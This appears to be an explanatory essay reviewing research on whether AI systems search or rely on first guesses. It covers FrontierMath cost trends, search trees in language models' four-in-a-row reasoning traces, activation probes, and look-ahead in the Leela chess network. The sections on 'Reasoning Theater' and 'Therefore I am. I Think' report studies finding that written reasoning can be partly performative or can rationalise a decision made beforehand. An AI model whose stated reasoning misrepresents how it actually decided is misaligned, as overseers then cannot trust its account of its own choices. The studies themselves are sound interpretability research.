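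Epoch AI argues that new abilities can be expensive at first but soon become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware, more efficient software and small models that learn from larger ones all contribute.

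This is consistent with Ord's comparison, which used the best models at release. Each new record can cost more than the last while the cost of matching an old one falls. The drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million also suggests that models now make more progress per token, as they would if the first guess had improved. But o4-mini was a small model, and GPT-5.2's higher price per token may mean it is larger, so part of the saving in tokens may come from more computation per token. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle on other work, so the cost of real tasks may be falling more slowly.

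## What reasoning traces and network internals show

Token counts measure how much a model writes, but not whether the writing is search. A model may write pages about an answer it already had, and a network may work through future moves within a single run. The comparisons so far don't account for either possibility, because they treat written reasoning as extra thinking and a single run as a pure first guess.

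### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Every pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The researchers chose this game because it probably appears online much less than chess, so the models were less likely to be playing from memory.

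For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered, with its own candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces, and the two trees were identical for 75% of these and had the same maximum depth for 98.6%. Most of the mismatches were small, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the findings about depth.

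Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-OSS-120B at medium and at high reasoning effort, since the weights are the same. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often. Extra deliberation therefore improved its play, but the larger trees may not be the reason, because higher effort also gives a model more room for other things, such as reading the board correctly.

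The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting each player's move separately, and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred a depth of four to six moves for people playing the same game. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once Chen and colleagues controlled for this, depth had no detectable effect on winning. They could have missed a modest effect, because they had only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

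### Two ways to choose from the same tree

A language model can write out a line of play and then choose a move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared rules for predicting a model's move from the tree of moves in its reasoning trace. Each rule uses a score $h$ for a position, based on features such as how many pieces each player has in a row. In this invented example, the trace contains two first moves and two replies to each.

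| First move | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 and 4 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule uses only the score right after the first move, so it ranks A above B. The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so it ranks B above A. Both rules then give each move a probability proportional to $e^V$, where $V$ is the move's value under that rule. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it 5%.

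A third rule mixes the two. When the opponent is next to move, the value of a position is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions after each reply. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the myopic rule and $\gamma = 1$ gives the full-tree rule. In the example, B overtakes A once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25.

The researchers fitted the scoring weights and $\gamma$ to each language model's moves, leaving out one model with too little data. The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 remaining models better than the full-tree rule. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. In the human study, tree search had predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule.

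With a more general set of scoring features, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but $\gamma$ was not always zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The claim that language models ignore deeper moves entirely is therefore too strong for these three, and a value of 0.44 would be enough to switch the choice in the example from A to B. The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage when a trace is incomplete. If the trace mentioned only the harmless reply to A, the rule would give A a value of 4 and predict poorly, even for a model that took replies into account.

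The trees were most useful for predicting the moves of models that considered few options. For these models, much of the decision is which moves to write down, and that depends on the policy's first guesses.

### Removing parts of the reasoning

Predicting a model's moves from its trace doesn't prove that the trace caused them. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelevery paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it considered. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave each of the three models its edited trace as its own reasoning, and made it choose a move again almost immediately.

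Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when other material was deleted too.

| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
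| The chosen move's discussion, except paragraphs about first moves only | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about opponent's replies only | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written reasoning matters, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in at least a third of turns for two of the models and nearly a third for the other. Restoring the shallow paragraphs reversed most of these changes, and restoring the replies added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper look-ahead has a negligible influence on the choice.

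The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because a shallow paragraph may contain the result of a deep one. Suppose a model works through four moves and then writes that its first move looks strong. That verdict remains when the four-move line is deleted, because it mentions only the first move. The result shows that the models didn't need to reread the deeper lines when choosing, but those lines may have influenced the verdict earlier. The myopic rule fits better, which is evidence against such an influence, so the two experiments together support the conclusion more strongly than either does alone.

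Ignoring deep lines may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may track the board less reliably with each move it imagines, so relying on positions many moves ahead could make its choices worse. They studied only one game, and the results may not apply to mathematics or to the proprietary models whose full traces they couldn't read.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

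When the whole discussion of the chosen move was deleted, the three models still chose that move in 40% to 68% of turns. It may already have been their most likely choice before they wrote anything. Researchers look for such early answers in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes its input. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from those activations.

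*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the model's activations just before the chain of thought begins. They average the activations separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with this direction. If the scores separate the eventual "yes" answers from the "no" answers, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

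In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B throughout their reasoning chains in three ways. At each point, they used a probe to predict the final answer. They also cut the chain short and made the model answer, and they asked another language model, which saw only the text so far, whether the chain had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before an answer appeared in the text. On the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond, their accuracy started near chance and improved as the chain went on. Stopping the chain once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Smaller models needed more of the chain to reach an answer on the same factual questions.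 The share of a chain that is search therefore depends on how hard the question is for the model, and a token count can greatly overstate the amount of search.

Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so it was not merely performative. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the backtracking and the shift happened at the same moment.

An early answer can also shape the reasoning that follows. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations along the direction that encoded this decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought then often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

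Other results suggest that decisions come later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can abstain from acting. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline. At the end, its score rose to 0.976, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But *Why2Speak* warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written.

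*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a related objection. Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word, whether or not it has settled on an answer. In one experiment, the probe could not detect the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. With a different model and task, the paper found that the final answer was easier to detect than the word about to appear. The objection is weaker against Boppana and colleagues' results on easy questions, because their probe succeeded long before the conclusion and the forced answers agreed with it.

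### Look-ahead within one run of a chess network

A chess network that runs once per move produces no reasoning trace, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for it in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since such puzzles are more likely to require look-ahead.

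They focused on the third move of the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. If the network considers that move when it chooses the first one, then disturbing the activations on the square where the third move lands should make the network less likely to find the first move. The test, called activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning first move.
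2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly alters this network's choice but barely affects the weaker network's.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations on a single square with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the winning move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, have fallen.

Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons.

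Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The interventions show that the network uses this information, which the probe alone cannot show.

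These experiments followed one line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it were comparing them. Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has learned thousands of attacking patterns might represent later moves because they belong to a pattern it recognises.

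### When the network finds a move and rejects it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer of the same network into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

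Most of the lost moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. The researchers suspected that the late layers push the network toward safe play, which works well in most positions. When they altered the activations to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. This is good evidence that the preference for safe play contributed to the errors, although the researchers don't know exactly how the network implements it.

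Leela's training can explain both the look-ahead and its limits. The network learned from the results of an earlier model's tree searches, so its first guess is partly a distillation of search. Looking a few moves ahead is one way to match those results, and networks trained on a search engine's evaluations to play without search may have learned something similar. But training doesn't guarantee that the network will reproduce the search in every position. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the lost puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training on such positions would have taught the network the right move, but they had probably never come up.

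A very small amount of external search would often have been enough. In 97% of the lost puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. In those puzzles, running the network once on each position and comparing the values would have corrected the choice between the two moves.

### How people improve at four-in-a-row

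The same question arises with human players. *Searching for answers* (2023) describes a long debate over whether their expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. To separate the two, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a model of tree search to people's moves. The model scores positions by their features, extends the most promising lines of play, drops poor ones and sometimes misses a feature. The model's estimates also helped predict how long people took to move and where they looked.

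Thirty people improved by about 90 Elo points over five laboratory sessions. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to more reliable judgement of each position, as players overlooked fewer features. Slightly worse scoring of positions lowered the gain by 6.6 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile game, the scoring of positions also improved with practice, probably because these players began with poorer judgement than the laboratory players.

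People given up to 20 seconds per move instead of five planned further ahead but played no better. The fitted model suggests that they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of planning further.

The gap between people's four to six moves and the language models' 1.78 is uncertain because the two figures measure different things. The human depth is inferred from moves, and van Opheusden and colleagues say it exceeds what players report and what earlier studies found. Their model of human play often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and it plans the later moves only loosely. The language models' depth comes only from what they wrote, so it would miss any look-ahead inside the network, like that found in Leela. Fitting the human model to the language models' moves alone would give a fairer comparison.

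Experience also affects how far ahead people search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of people facing an unfamiliar game with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that newcomers rely on quick, shallow simulation. They think language models choose moves in much the same way, even when their traces look like an expert's.

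### Where the first guess ends

Where intuition ends and search begins depends partly on the unit the observer chooses, and nothing in the network determines which unit is correct. In Sandmann and colleagues' tests, Leela played at 993 Elo when its moves were read from the sixth layer and at 2,268 when they were read from the final output. All of that computation belongs to the first guess if the unit is one run of the network, but if the unit is a layer, the later layers are further thinking and add nearly 1,300 points. Some of that gain may only reflect how hard it is to read a move from an early layer.

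The line between intuition and search also depends partly on the system. A network's fixed number of layers limits how far it can look ahead in a single run, while tree search and written reasoning can go further. Experimenters have to test separately whether a language model uses the reasoning it writes. The answer to a hard question may depend on that reasoning, but on an easy factual question, a long chain may add almost nothing to an answer the model already has.

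The division that azsantosk drew in 2023 is therefore more useful for measuring gains from a stated starting point than for separating two kinds of mechanism, because training can move look-ahead from an external search into the network that makes the first guess.
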